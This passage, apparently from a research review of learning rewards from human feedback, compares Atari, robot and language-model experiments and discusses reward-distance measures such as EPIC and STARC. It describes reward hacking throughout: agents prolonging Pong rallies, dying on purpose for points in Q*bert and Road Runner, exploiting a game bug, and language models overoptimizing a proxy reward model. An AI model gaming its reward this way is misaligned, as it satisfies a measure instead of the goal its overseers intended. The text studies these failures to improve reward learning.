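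This reward model is accurate on the play it learned from. It fails because the agent can now return the ball reliably and must choose between prolonging a rally and winning it, a choice that did not arise in the early clips.

Continued feedback can correct both kinds of failure because clips of the new behavior soon reach the annotator. Suppose the reward model gives a total reward of 5 to a clip in which the agent exploits an error and 1 to a clip in which it scores a real point. After the correction for random answers, the model predicts a 93% chance that the annotator will prefer the first clip. If the annotator prefers the second, the loss is 2.7, compared with 0.07 for the expected answer, so training strongly reduces the reward for the exploit.

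The annotator still needs an example of better behavior to compare with the bad behavior. If both clips showed an endless rally, the annotator would rate them equal, and the reward model would not learn that winning a point is better, however many such pairs it was trained on. The agent has to win a point occasionally, perhaps through a random action, so that the annotator can prefer that clip to one of an endless rally.

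Ibarz and colleagues found lasting reward hacking only when they froze the reward model. When labeling continued, the score sometimes dropped while the learned reward rose, especially when some labels were wrong, but the score later recovered. They conclude that online feedback "is effective in preventing reward hacking in Atari games".

The evidence supports this for the set-ups tested but gives little support for it elsewhere. It covers nine games, and the published curves for three of them show one run each. The Pong result comes from an experiment with three runs, in which the rally appeared only some of the time. The frozen reward models also appear to have been trained on simulated labels, since only those experiments had several runs to choose the best from. Simulated labels come from the score, so they identify every worthless clip. A person who sees 1.7 seconds of play may miss some,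 so continued human feedback could be less effective.

### Comparing two rewards without training an agent

So far, the main test of a learned reward has been to train an agent on it and look at the game score. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, call this the rollout method and describe two ways it can mislead. A correct reward looks bad if the agent fails to learn from it, and a wrong reward can look good. Suppose a user prefers outcome A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks A first, C second and B third. The agent still goes to A and scores well. If A later becomes unreachable, the agent will go to C, the worst outcome.

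Gleave and colleagues instead measure the distance between the learned reward and the true one directly. Their measure, Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), ignores differences that never change which policy is best. Two rewards $R_A$ and $R_B$ count as equivalent if

$$R_B = \lambda R_A + F, \qquad F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where $s$ is the current state, $s'$ the next state and $\lambda$ a positive scale. The function $\Phi$, called a potential, gives every state a number. Researchers call the added term $F$ potential shaping. It pays the agent for moving to states with a higher potential and charges it for moving back. Adding a constant to every reward is a special case when $\gamma$ is less than 1.

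In a hypothetical game with only two places, the potential is 0 far from a ladder and 1 near it, and the discount factor is 0.9. The agent receives a reward of 0.9 for walking to the ladder and −1 for walking away. With the second reward discounted, a round trip yields 0.9 − 0.9 × 1 = 0, so the agent gains nothing by going back and forth. A learned reward that rewarded the approach without penalizing the retreat would not be equivalent to the true one, and could trap the agent as annotators' hints did in the exploration games.

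To remove shaping, EPIC converts each reward to a standard form:

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$

Here $a$ is the action taken in state $s$, while $S$, $S'$ and $A$ are states and an action drawn at random, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over those draws. In the ladder game, if both places are equally likely, the four terms for the walk to the ladder are 0.9, −0.495, −0.45 and 0.045. They add up to zero, so the standard form contains no trace of the bonus. EPIC then measures how strongly the two standardized rewards correlate over a chosen set of transitions:

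$$D_{\text{EPIC}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

Here $\rho$ is the Pearson correlation. The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, about 0.71 for unrelated ones and 1 for opposite ones. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) explains that such a measure is a pseudometric, not a metric, because rewards with different numerical values can be at distance zero.

Gleave and colleagues also prove a limit on regret, meaning the true return an agent loses by following the best policy for the learned reward instead of the best one for the true reward. The regret is at most

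$$\frac{16\,K\,\lVert R\rVert_2\,D_{\text{EPIC}}}{1-\gamma},$$

where $\lVert R\rVert_2$ is the typical size of the true reward and $K$ is a number, at least 1, that grows when the chosen transitions represent the agents' behavior poorly. The guarantee is loose in practice. With a discount factor of 0.99, $K = 1$ and a distance of 0.07, the limit is about 112 times the typical reward. An agent that received a typical reward at every step would collect only 100 times as much. The result is more useful as a proof that regret must vanish as the distance approaches zero.

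### A maze with a misleading reward

Gleave and colleagues tested EPIC on a task where a point must move around a wall to reach a goal. They trained reward models by several methods, measured each model's distance from the true reward, and then trained new agents on each model, both in the original maze and in a second one with the wall in a different position. The "regression" model learned from exact rewards, and "preferences" is the method of Christiano and colleagues. AIRL infers a reward from demonstrations while training an agent alongside it. Returns closer to zero are better.

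| Reward | Distance, random play | Distance, expert play | Distance, mixture | Return, original maze | Return, changed maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Regression | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Preferences | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| AIRL, states only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, states and actions | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
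| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.000 | 0.397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

For the four learned rewards, a small distance went with a good return in both mazes. The agents that trained alongside the two AIRL rewards did well in the original maze, with returns of −5.4 and −5.1, but new agents trained on the finished rewards did very badly, as also happened with frozen reward models on Atari.

Gleave and colleagues designed the last reward, Mirage, to get a misleadingly low distance from the measure. It equals the true reward except near one spot behind the wall, where it gives a higher reward than the goal does. An expert never goes there, so on expert play Mirage is practically indistinguishable from the true reward. On a mixture of expert and random play, which sometimes reaches the spot, the distance rises to 0.397.

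Gleave and colleagues summarized plots like the Atari ones with the correlation between the true and learned returns, which they used as a baseline for EPIC. When computed on expert play, this correlation also did not reveal the error in Mirage. Ibarz and colleagues had drawn the points in their Atari plots only from the play of a successful agent, so an error like Mirage's would not have appeared in them. Including clips from random or badly trained agents would make the check considerably stronger.

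### Objections to EPIC

EPIC's standard form pairs states drawn independently, which can produce transitions that never occur, such as a jump through the wall of the maze. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) objects that a learned reward is unreliable on such transitions because it was not trained on them. The paper's alternative, DARD, mostly uses next states that can follow the current one. The objection is serious for Atari because the true reward there is the difference between two scores, so pairing two unrelated Frostbite screens could produce a single reward of thousands of points.

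In *STARC*, Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) raise a different objection, that EPIC's guarantee compares regret with the size of the reward rather than with how much the agent could lose. Suppose every policy earns around 1,000 points, and the best earns only one point more than the worst. An agent that follows the worst policy has failed completely, but its regret is tiny relative to the reward. They prove that EPIC cannot limit regret as a share of the range between the best and worst policies. They also show that it can assign a positive distance to two rewards that rank all policies identically.

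Their own family of measures, STARC, removes one more harmless difference. If an action has two equally likely outcomes, paying 10 for one and nothing for the other is worth the same on average as paying 5 for each. One version uses the standard form

$$c(R)(s,a,s') = \mathbb{E}_{S'}\big[R(s,a,S') - V^\pi(s) + \gamma V^\pi(S')\big],$$

where $V^\pi(s)$ is the return that some fixed policy $\pi$, such as random play, can expect from state $s$. After rescaling, two rewards are at distance zero exactly when they rank all policies the same way. A small distance guarantees a small worst-case regret, and a large distance guarantees that some pair of policies would produce a large one.

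Skalse and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments with 32 states and four actions. EPIC had a correlation of 0.778 with actual regret, DARD 0.782, and the STARC measure above 0.856. Details of the calculation mattered more than the choice among these three. When the researchers kept EPIC's standard form but rescaled and measured distance differently, the correlation fell to 0.052.

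STARC buys its stronger guarantee by giving up some generality, because its distance applies to one environment. EPIC's standard form does not depend on how the environment works, and Gleave and colleagues point out that no such measure can guarantee a minimum regret everywhere. In a game where actions have no effect, even the worst reward does no harm. An experimenter who will use a reward in the same game therefore has good reason to prefer STARC, while one who expects the game to change may prefer EPIC. (Gleave is an author of both papers.)

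STARC is also hard to estimate outside small environments. In Reacher, where a simulated arm has to reach a target, Skalse and colleagues compared the true reward with a shaped version of itself. The correct distance is 0, but the estimate was 0.90. The estimates were 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for the reversed reward, so the order was right although the values were not. An experimenter could use such estimates to rank several reward models, but not to conclude that one of them is safe.

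### Accurate predictions and bad agents

The simplest test of a reward model is to hold back some labels and count how many it predicts correctly. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He et al., 2022) shows that a model can pass this test easily and still be useless for training. The researchers used Reacher and two assistive tasks, in which a robot feeds a person or scratches an itch on the person's arm. They trained each reward model on 52,326 simulated comparisons. They then trained one agent on the learned reward and one on the true reward, and evaluated both agents under both rewards.

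| Task | Correct predictions | Learned reward: true-reward agent | Learned reward: learned-reward agent | True reward: true-reward agent | True reward: learned-reward agent | Success: true-reward agent | Success: learned-reward agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 3.4 | 45.0 | −5.6 | −42.7 | 83% | 10% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 124.0 | 277.2 | 128.9 | −27.4 | 99% | 60% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 10.3 | 16.6 | 248.4 | −47.2 | 97% | 1% |

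Scoring both agents under both rewards distinguishes poor optimization from a faulty reward model, two of the four causes. If the second agent had only optimized badly, the learned reward would have been higher for the first agent, which does the task well. In all three tasks it was higher for the second agent, which does the task badly, so the fault is in the reward model.

In the feeding task, successful robots nearly always approach the mouth from the front. The reward model learned to reward a decrease in the spoon's position relative to the mouth instead of a decrease in its distance from the mouth. The two measures agree until the spoon reaches the mouth. Beyond that point the learned reward keeps rising, so the robot moves the spoon toward the back of the person's head. In Reacher, fast movement coincided with slightly higher rewards in the training data, and the agent learned to fold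 its arm and spin.

The test comparisons could not reveal these errors because, like the training comparisons, they came from a skilled agent whose actions the researchers had partly replaced with random ones. No such agent spins its arm at high speed for long. The data are also less varied than the number of comparisons implies, because the comparisons are all the possible pairs of 324 recordings, and each recording appears in 323 of them.

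When Tien and colleagues used simulated annotators that gave some wrong labels, like those of Lee and colleagues, the agents' performance fell sharply, but accuracy on the test comparisons stayed high. For two of the annotators, accuracy was at least as high as with perfect labels. One model with 99.5% accuracy on held-out labels led to worse results than another with 98.5%.

The researchers used EPIC to compare the learned rewards with the true reward. The rewards learned from faulty labels were closer to the true reward than those learned from perfect labels on situations from the training data, but farther away on situations that the agents reached later. The second measurement is the relevant one, but it requires training an agent first, which EPIC was supposed to avoid.

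Tien and colleagues tried several remedies. Removing irrelevant measurements, such as joint speed, helped greatly in Reacher but not in the feeding task, where the misleading measurement was itself relevant. Adding a signal for a successful scratch greatly improved the scratching robot's performance. Penalizing the agent for leaving familiar situations made performance worse, because the agent learned to exploit the penalty too.

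The researchers selected these tasks because they show the problem, so the results do not measure how common it is. The comparisons were also fixed in advance, as with the frozen models on Atari, and continued feedback might have corrected some of the errors. The experiment is still strong evidence that accuracy on held-out comparisons is not enough to validate a reward model, even with tens of thousands of perfect labels.

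### Recent tests in control tasks

Later experiments found that better predictions sometimes lead to better agents and sometimes make no difference. *ResponseRank* (2025) presents a method that learns which option an annotator prefers and how strongly. In simulated control tasks, the researchers derived preference strength from the difference in true return. The method generally produced more accurate reward models and better agents, but the experiments were small, and many of the differences could be due to chance.

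*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) reports no such benefit on 12 tasks in which agents learn from fixed recordings. Some reward models predicted preferences much better than others, but the agents trained with them performed about equally well. Learning from recordings may hide differences between rewards, since Yang and colleagues found that agents can do well on some tasks of this kind even with a reward of zero. The paper notes that others have seen the same mismatch in language models.

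Because the agent's return is an indirect measure, some researchers now report how well a reward model ranks whole episodes. *LEMUR* (2026) points out that a learned reward can correlate well with the true one at each step and still rank complete behaviors wrongly. For example, a Pong model that gives the true reward plus 0.01 at every step correlates perfectly with the true reward, but it gives 41 to a 21–0 win that takes 2,000 steps and 95 to a five-point loss that takes 10,000. Adding a constant is harmless only when all episodes are equally long or never end.

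*Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) relies entirely on a ranking measure of this kind, partly because training agents in its environments would take too many resources. It also argues that a ranking test covers all the recorded behaviors, while an agent's return reflects only the ones that the learned reward rates highest. This broader coverage helps in judging whether a reward is right in general. But an agent seeks out the highest-rated behaviors, so one badly overrated behavior can ruin the agent's performance while barely affecting the average ranking.

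The recordings used in a ranking test should include plenty of failures. *Position* (2026) compared the rankings of three robot reward models with people's rankings, since the tasks had no known reward. The models ordered 72% to 77% of pairs correctly on simple tasks such as picking up and placing an object, and did worse on tasks that require finer judgment. They also predicted high rewards throughout, which the paper links to a lack of failed attempts in their training data.

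*Goodhart in the Planner* (2026) measures how the damage grows as optimization becomes stronger. Instead of training an agent, the experiments use a planner that samples possible actions and favors those with a high learned reward. The researchers made it search harder and recorded the true return. Within each task, the change in true return roughly followed

$$\Delta J = a d - b d^2,$$

where $d$ is the distance that the search moved the planner's behavior. If $a$ and $b$ are both positive, the return rises at first, peaks at $d = a/2b$ and then falls. For two simulated walking robots, the peaks came at distances of about 1.2 and 1.0. By the formula, all of the gain would be gone at twice those distances. In a window-opening task the return rose throughout, while in a drawer task and a plate-sliding task it fell from the start.

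The researchers also ran the planner with the true reward, as a counterpart to the first row of the table of causes, which showed how much of the loss came from the planner itself. On three tasks (one walking robot, the drawer and the plate), the planner with the learned reward immediately scored lower than the planner with the true reward, and the gap reached 590 to 720 points when it searched hard. On the walking robot, the planner with the learned reward was therefore already behind while its own return was still rising.

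More labels helped in the drawer task, where light optimization became beneficial at about 1,200. With the same 300 pairs of clips, human labels gave somewhat worse results than simulated ones, although the margins of error overlapped. In the plate-sliding task, light optimization was not beneficial even with 2,000 labels.

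## Where the game score is a poor standard of success

Researchers may call an objective well-specified because a program can compute it exactly, or because an agent that maximizes it does what people wanted. Atari scores are only guaranteed to meet the first condition. The programmers who wrote the scoring rules wanted to entertain people at home and had no reason to anticipate an agent that would practice for years.

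An exact score is enough to check whether a method has recovered that score from feedback. But the score can show whether an agent has learned to play the game as people understand it only if it also rewards the right behavior. Machado and colleagues warn that in some games, an agent can raise its score by repeating a loop of small rewards while ignoring what people would consider the main goal. They use the score anyway because it is the most common measure of performance.

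A well-known loop of this kind comes from CoastRunners, a boat racing game outside the ALE. An agent learned to circle forever, collecting power-ups for bonus points, and never finished the race. Shah, Wild and colleagues (2021) argue in *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* that such failures happen because the agent treats the reward function as definitive about what to do in every possible situation. They prefer to treat the reward function as evidence of what the designer wants, and this evidence may be flawed or incomplete.

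### Refusing to play

In three games of the 2013 study, a player that did nothing beat all five learning agents. The table compares that player's scores with those of random play, the best learning agent, and the UCT planner, which could simulate moves before making them.

| Game | Random play | Best learner | Doing nothing | UCT planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double Dunk | −15.6 | −13.1 | 0 | 24.0 |
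| Journey Escape | −18,202 | −8,441 | 0 | 7,683 |
| Tennis | −24.0 | −0.1 | 0 | 2.8 |

The planner earned positive scores in all three games, so the score does rank good play above inaction. But an agent has to become fairly good before playing is worth the risk. Suppose that each point in Tennis is worth +1 if the agent wins it and −1 if it loses, and that the agent wins a fraction $p$ of the points. Its average reward per point is then

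$$p - (1 - p) = 2p - 1.$$

In Tennis, an agent that improves from winning 10% of its points to winning 40% is a much better player, and its average reward rises from −0.8 to −0.2. It would still score higher by refusing to serve, which earns 0. Bellemare and colleagues note that an agent needs fairly elaborate behavior to get any positive reward, while simple behavior avoids the negative ones. Their five learners all averaged between −0.1 and −0.2, so they had probably learned to avoid playing.

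This makes errors in a learned reward harder to diagnose. In Pong, endless rallies showed that a reward model had missed half of the scoring rule. In Tennis, an agent might stall even if it were trained on the true reward, so an experimenter cannot attribute stalling to the reward model without checking how an agent with the true reward behaves.

### Dying for points

Better play would have raised the score in Tennis, but in Q\*bert, agents have found ways to earn points that have little to do with completing the levels. In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) trained agents on eight Atari games with an evolution strategy. In each round, their program made 798 variants of a network by adding random noise to its 1.7 million weights, and played one game with each. It then combined the 50 variants with the highest scores, counting the better ones more heavily, and started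 the next round from the result.

The researchers did not clip rewards, and they let each training episode continue after the player lost a life so that agents could learn strategies spanning several lives. One Q\*bert agent learned such a strategy. It collected some points at the start and then stopped trying to complete the level. It waited until an enemy was right next to it and jumped off the platform, and the enemy followed. The agent lost a life, but killing the enemy earned enough points for an extra life, so it could keep repeating the cycle. The T-REX agent's trick of luring Coily off the pyramid was similar.

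Another Q\*bert agent found a bug in the game. It completed the first level and then jumped from platform to platform, seemingly at random. The platforms began to blink, and the score climbed to nearly a million within the time limit without the game advancing to the second round. Chrabaszcz and colleagues could not explain why.

The bug did not work every time. When the same network played 30 games that differed only in their starting conditions, 22 ended with a low score. The highest average for any of the researchers' Q\*bert networks was 263,242, with a standard deviation of 433,050, which is about what eight games near a million and 22 low ones would produce. That average is almost three times the expert's average of 89,210 in the recordings used by Ibarz and colleagues. A researcher who saw only the two averages would conclude that the network was much better at Q\*bert than the expert,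 although it usually did badly and its best games depended on the bug.

The score does not show whether an agent has found an exploit or a clever strategy. In Breakout, the best agent in the same study made a hole at one side of the wall and sent the ball through it, as strong players do. In Space Invaders, the best agent hit the mother ship, which appears only occasionally, with 100% accuracy. In Alien, an agent picked up an item that made it invincible, then waited where new enemies appear to collect the reward for eliminating them. Chrabaszcz and colleagues observe that agents trained on unclipped rewards favor high-value events, sometimes at the expense of the main objective. All of these strategies earn points in ways the games allow. People admire the tunnel in Breakout and object to the deaths in Q\*bert because they have an idea of what each game is about, which is not part of the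 score.

Road Runner has a similar exploit. The player controls a bird that earns points by eating birdseed and knocking out the Coyote, and loses a life if the Coyote touches it. On Level 1 the bird can easily escape by running away, but *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) explains that agents often learn to die there on purpose. Dying at a precise moment makes the player repeat part of Level 1, where the agent earns more points than on Level 2, which takes a long time to master. The paper calls this a local optimum in which a human player would never get stuck. Small changes to the agent's behavior lower its score, even though some very different behavior might raise it.

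*Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations* (2017), the paper that introduced DQfD, reports that agents typically reach superhuman scores in Road Runner by using a score exploit that differs greatly from the way people play. The best human recording in that study scored 20,200. An agent can therefore get a high human-normalized score in this game while repeatedly dying on the first level.

If the training episode ended whenever the player lost a life, the agent would not benefit from either of these deliberate deaths, because it would expect no further reward. Machado and colleagues advise continuing until the game is over, which is reasonable for measuring general ability but allows the exploits in these two games.

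People labeling clips of Road Runner would probably mark down any clip in which the Coyote catches the bird, as Christiano and colleagues told their contractors to do with deaths in general. An agent trained on those labels would have a reason to keep running and reach Level 2, where it might score fewer points than an agent that uses the exploit. A researcher who judged the two agents by score would then conclude that the human labels had failed.

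A simulated annotator would not necessarily prevent the exploit. It compares clips only by the points scored in them, so the reward model would learn that birdseed is valuable, and the agent could still discover that dying leads back to more birdseed. If it did, the method would have recovered the score, including its unwanted incentive to die.

### Keeping level with other cars

Some goals are unrelated to the score. Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips with 900 comparisons and a two-legged one to move forward on one leg with 800, using less than an hour of feedback for each. For their third new behavior, they trained the Enduro agent for 4 million frames to keep level with other cars.

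The game score can't show whether an Enduro agent has learned to keep pace with traffic. A faster car earns points faster, so an agent that raced past the other cars would fail at the task but score higher. A low score wouldn't indicate success either, because a car that keeps pace might earn about as much as one that speeds and crashes.

For goals like these, Christiano and colleagues use what they call a qualitative evaluation. They state the goal in ordinary language, ask a person how well the agent's behavior fulfills it, and publish videos. They also supplied the feedback themselves, and they give no independent ratings of the results. Readers can use the videos to check a backflip, because anyone can see whether the robot lands upright, but it is harder to judge how consistently a car keeps pace over a whole episode.

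The instruction for the Enduro task is also open to interpretation. Annotators are supposed to favor clips in which the car neither passes others nor gets passed, but the instruction includes a note that having no cars around is "OK too". An agent that stayed on an empty stretch of road would satisfy this wording without keeping level with another car. Whether it had succeeded would depend on whether the judge went by the wording or the idea behind it.

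An experimenter could write a better test of whether the agent keeps level with traffic. A program could count how often the agent's car passes another and how often another passes it, and the experimenter could withhold that count just like a game score. Keeping level would then be another known reward, and the experimenter could measure how far the agent fell short. Rewritten games such as those in JAXtari make it easier to add such rules. This works only because a few lines of code can define keeping level.

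### Whether results on scores transfer to human goals

The programs that compute game scores are short, since each is part of a game that fits into a few kilobytes. Most points come from events visible on the screen, such as a ball leaving the court or a fish disappearing. People's goals for a household robot may take pages to describe and may depend on things that no camera shows. A critic can therefore argue that recovering a game score is weak evidence that a method could recover such goals.

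The robotics experiments of Christiano and colleagues show that a reward function can include things an annotator cannot see. The standard reward functions for their simulated robots penalized large torques, meaning strong twisting forces at the joints. Annotators cannot see torque in a video clip, so the researchers sensibly removed the penalty before they began. But this meant adjusting the "true" reward to suit the feedback. The owner of a real robot might care a good deal about wear on the motors, and no number of video comparisons would convey that.

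Shah and colleagues also object that the design of many Atari games makes it obvious what the player is supposed to do, because an agent that fails to take the right actions gets stuck or dies. They cite a 2018 study by Burda and colleagues in which agents driven purely by curiosity tended to get high scores although they never received a reward. According to *BEDD* (2023), which presents a dataset for the same competition, in some Atari games anything other than the intended play kills the player and returns it to the start. A curious agent has already seen the start many times, so to keep finding something new it has to survive and make progress, which usually earns points.

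The same thing happens with simulated robots. Shah and colleagues cite an experiment with Hopper, the one-legged robot, in which the agent received the same reward, $\log 2$ or about 0.69, at every step whatever it did. The agent still reached a true return of 1,000, about a third of an expert's, because a robot that stays upright longer collects more of both the constant reward and the true one.

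Christiano and colleagues hid the ends of episodes from their agents because they had seen part of this problem. A robot given the same reward at every step would then gain nothing by staying upright. Hiding the ends works less well against a curious agent on Atari, because the game still returns to its familiar opening screens after the player loses. This matters most for methods that seek variety. On Atari, for example, PEBBLE's first stage, which uses no feedback, might raise the score by itself.

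Researchers can measure this effect by including an agent that explores but receives no feedback. Suppose that random play scores 100 points in some game, a curious agent 600, an agent with a learned reward 700 and an agent with the true reward 1,000. On the usual scale, which starts from random play, the learned reward achieves

$$\frac{700 - 100}{1000 - 100} \approx 67\%$$

of what the true reward does. Starting from the curious agent, it achieves only

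$$\frac{700 - 600}{1000 - 600} = 25\%.$$

The second figure is a better estimate of how much the feedback contributed, at least if the agent with the learned reward explores in a similar way.

This objection largely does not apply to the Enduro agent that kept level with traffic. Nothing in the game encourages a driver to match the speed of the other cars, and a curious agent would have no obvious reason to do so, so the agent must have learned this from the comparisons. The game score cannot be used to measure success in this experiment, but the experiment is better evidence than a high score in Pong that comparisons can convey a goal the game does not suggest.

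Supporters of known rewards can reply that a test may be worth running even if passing it proves little. On this view, a method meant to learn human goals in general must also be able to learn simple, visible ones, so failing to recover a game score counts against it.

The endless rallies in Pong support this reply. They came from gathering all the labels too early, and that problem doesn't depend on the score being simple or visible. A household robot would also change its behavior as it learned, so labels from its first clumsy attempts would not cover most of what it did later. The experiment therefore gives a reason to expect trouble with goals that nobody can write down, though success in Pong could not have ruled out such trouble.

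A low game score is not always a sign of failure. In Tennis, an agent trained on the true reward may also stall, so a low score may reflect the difficulty of the game. In Road Runner, an agent trained on human labels could score poorly because it had learned to stay alive, as the annotators wanted. The score may also miss a real failure, such as when an Enduro agent is meant to keep level with traffic but doesn't.

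A failure is most informative when the labels come from the score and an agent trained on the true reward does well, because the failure must then come from the method or the experimental set-up. When people provide the labels, someone also has to watch the agent play, because the labelers may have had a different goal from the one the score measures.

Even under these conditions, a method that fails with simulated labels may still work with labels from people. In the ordinary version of Enduro, for example, people's labels supplied guidance that the score lacked. The reply therefore holds better for faults such as missing late labels, which would affect any annotator, than for a poor result whose cause is unknown.

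### Judging agents without a score

Shah and colleagues designed the BASALT competition around goals that they expected to be hard to write as a reward function. It takes place in Minecraft, an open-ended building game. Players pursue many different aims, so the game itself provides less indication of what an agent should do. Each of the competition's four tasks has only a written description. Agents have to find a cave, build a waterfall and take a scenic picture of it, pen up a pair of animals in a village, or build a house that matches its neighbors without damaging the village.

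The waterfall task shows how such a goal differs from a score. The agent starts in steep hills with two buckets of water and a snowball, which it throws to take the picture. A program could probably check whether water is falling somewhere. The judges also consider how attractive the picture is, and Shah and colleagues did not expect anyone to write a program to judge that.

People therefore compare videos of two agents and choose the one that did the task better. A rating system called TrueSkill turns these choices into a score for each agent, much as chess ratings come from the results of games. The organizers rescale each task's scores to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so that no single task dominates, and then average each agent's scores over the four tasks.

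This design avoids treating a convenient number as the goal, but it gives up much of what makes Atari useful. Other judges may choose differently, so researchers cannot reproduce a result exactly, although Shah and colleagues expect repeated evaluations to give similar rankings. Judges may also overlook something important or give too much weight to something trivial. Shah and colleagues do not consider this a major problem for the competition, because they tell participants to aim for what the judges will prefer. That is fair to the participants, but it makes the judges' preferences the standard of success, and these can differ from what the task's designers intended.

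Human comparisons can establish that one agent's waterfall is better than another's, but they are less useful for finding out why an agent failed. With a hidden Atari score, researchers can train a second agent on the true reward or plot the learned reward against it. They can do neither in the waterfall task because they have no true reward.

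## Reference rewards and simulated feedback for language models

Language tasks usually have no built-in score like an Atari game's, so researchers who want to repeat the Atari experiments with text have to choose something to serve as the true reward. They usually use a large reward model, a strong language model that acts as the annotator, or an automated check, such as a set of hidden software tests. The rest of the design changes little. The policy is a language model, an episode is one response to a prompt, and the annotator compares two responses instead of two clips of gameplay.

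### A large reward model in place of the score

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) studies how hard researchers can optimize a language model against a learned reward before its responses get worse. Measuring this takes more labels than the team could afford to buy from people, so they treated the output of a 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT, an early instruction-following system at OpenAI, as the true reward. They call this model the gold reward model.

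The gold model scored pairs of responses to the same prompt, and the response with the higher score was always labeled as preferred, as with the simulated annotators on Atari. Gao and colleagues made 100,000 comparisons this way and set aside 10% for checking. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the rest. They then optimized a language model against each small reward model, which received no further labels, and recorded the gold reward during optimization.

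The experiments used two optimization methods. In best-of-$n$ sampling, the language model writes $n$ responses and the reward model picks the one it scores highest, so no further training is needed. In reinforcement learning, PPO changes the language model's weights to raise the learned reward.

To put the amount of optimization on a scale, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the optimized policy $\pi$ and the initial one $\pi_0$:

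$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right], \qquad d = \sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)}$$

The divergence is zero if the policy has not changed. It would be ln 10, or about 2.3, if every response $y$ that the new policy produces had become ten times as likely. For best-of-$n$ sampling, the researchers calculated it as $\log n - (n-1)/n$.

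The gold reward, measured from its starting value, followed one curve for best-of-$n$ sampling and another for reinforcement learning:

$$R_{\text{bo}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. The best-of-$n$ curve has the same form as the one *Goodhart in the Planner* later fitted to simulated robots. It peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, while the curve for reinforcement learning peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. The table shows the best-of-$n$ curve for the invented values $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$.

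| Responses to choose from | KL divergence | Distance $d$ | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

With these values, choosing from 60,000 responses gives a worse result than choosing from ten. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data only up to $n$ = 1,000, and it then predicted the gold reward well at $n$ = 60,000. This is much stronger evidence for the formula than a curve fitted afterward would be. They acknowledge that their formula for reinforcement learning cannot be right very close to the start, where its slope is infinite.

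Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$ and so tolerated more optimization. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Reinforcement learning required a much larger distance $d$ than best-of-$n$ sampling for the same gain, so $d$ is not a fair way to compare the two methods.

### Why the gold reward rises and then falls

A reward model's score for a response is the gold reward plus an error, and choosing responses with high scores also selects for errors in their favor. In the simplest case, the error is random noise unrelated to quality, and both are normally distributed. The expected gold reward then rises by a fixed share of any rise in the learned reward:

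$$\frac{\text{Var(gold)}}{\text{Var(gold)} + \text{Var(error)}}$$

If the two variances are equal, a response that scores 2 points above average will have a gold reward only 1 point above average. Selecting more strongly for high scores therefore raises the gold reward by less than it raises the score, but still raises it, so this kind of noise can't explain why the gold reward eventually falls.

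Gao and colleagues think the fall comes mainly from responses unlike any in the training data. If the longer answer was better in every comparison the reward model learned from, optimization will favor ever longer answers, even far past the point where extra words help. A similar problem caused the endless rallies in Pong.

The gold reward can fall from the start of optimization instead of rising first. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) works out two cases exactly, in a toy model with a few possible outputs and a known gold reward that starts at 0.31. In one case, the learned reward overrates outputs that are poor but rare. Best-of-$n$ selection raises the gold reward to 0.68, then settles on one of those outputs, and the gold reward drops toward 0.10. In the other case, the learned reward overrates an output that is already common, and the gold reward falls from the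 start. The largest error is 0.9 in both cases, so the size of a reward model's worst error does not determine whether light optimization will help.

### More comparisons and fresh ones

On Atari, continued feedback corrected a reward model as the agent's behavior changed. Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit for language models. If training covers the distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, every round adds $(d/k)(\alpha - \beta \log(d/k))$. The total is

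$$d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d + \beta \log k),$$

which is $\beta d \log k$ more than training in one go. With $\beta = 0.25$ and $d = 4$, four rounds would add about 1.4. This is a calculation, not an experiment, and it assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same in every round.

*Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) reports less encouraging results from a later experiment. It uses an expert language model's scores as the reference and repeatedly updates a smaller reward model to match them. The updates brought the two back into agreement, but when the smaller model had learned only from numerical scores, over-optimization returned within 200 training steps of every update. A version that also learned from the expert's written comments resisted over-optimization considerably better.

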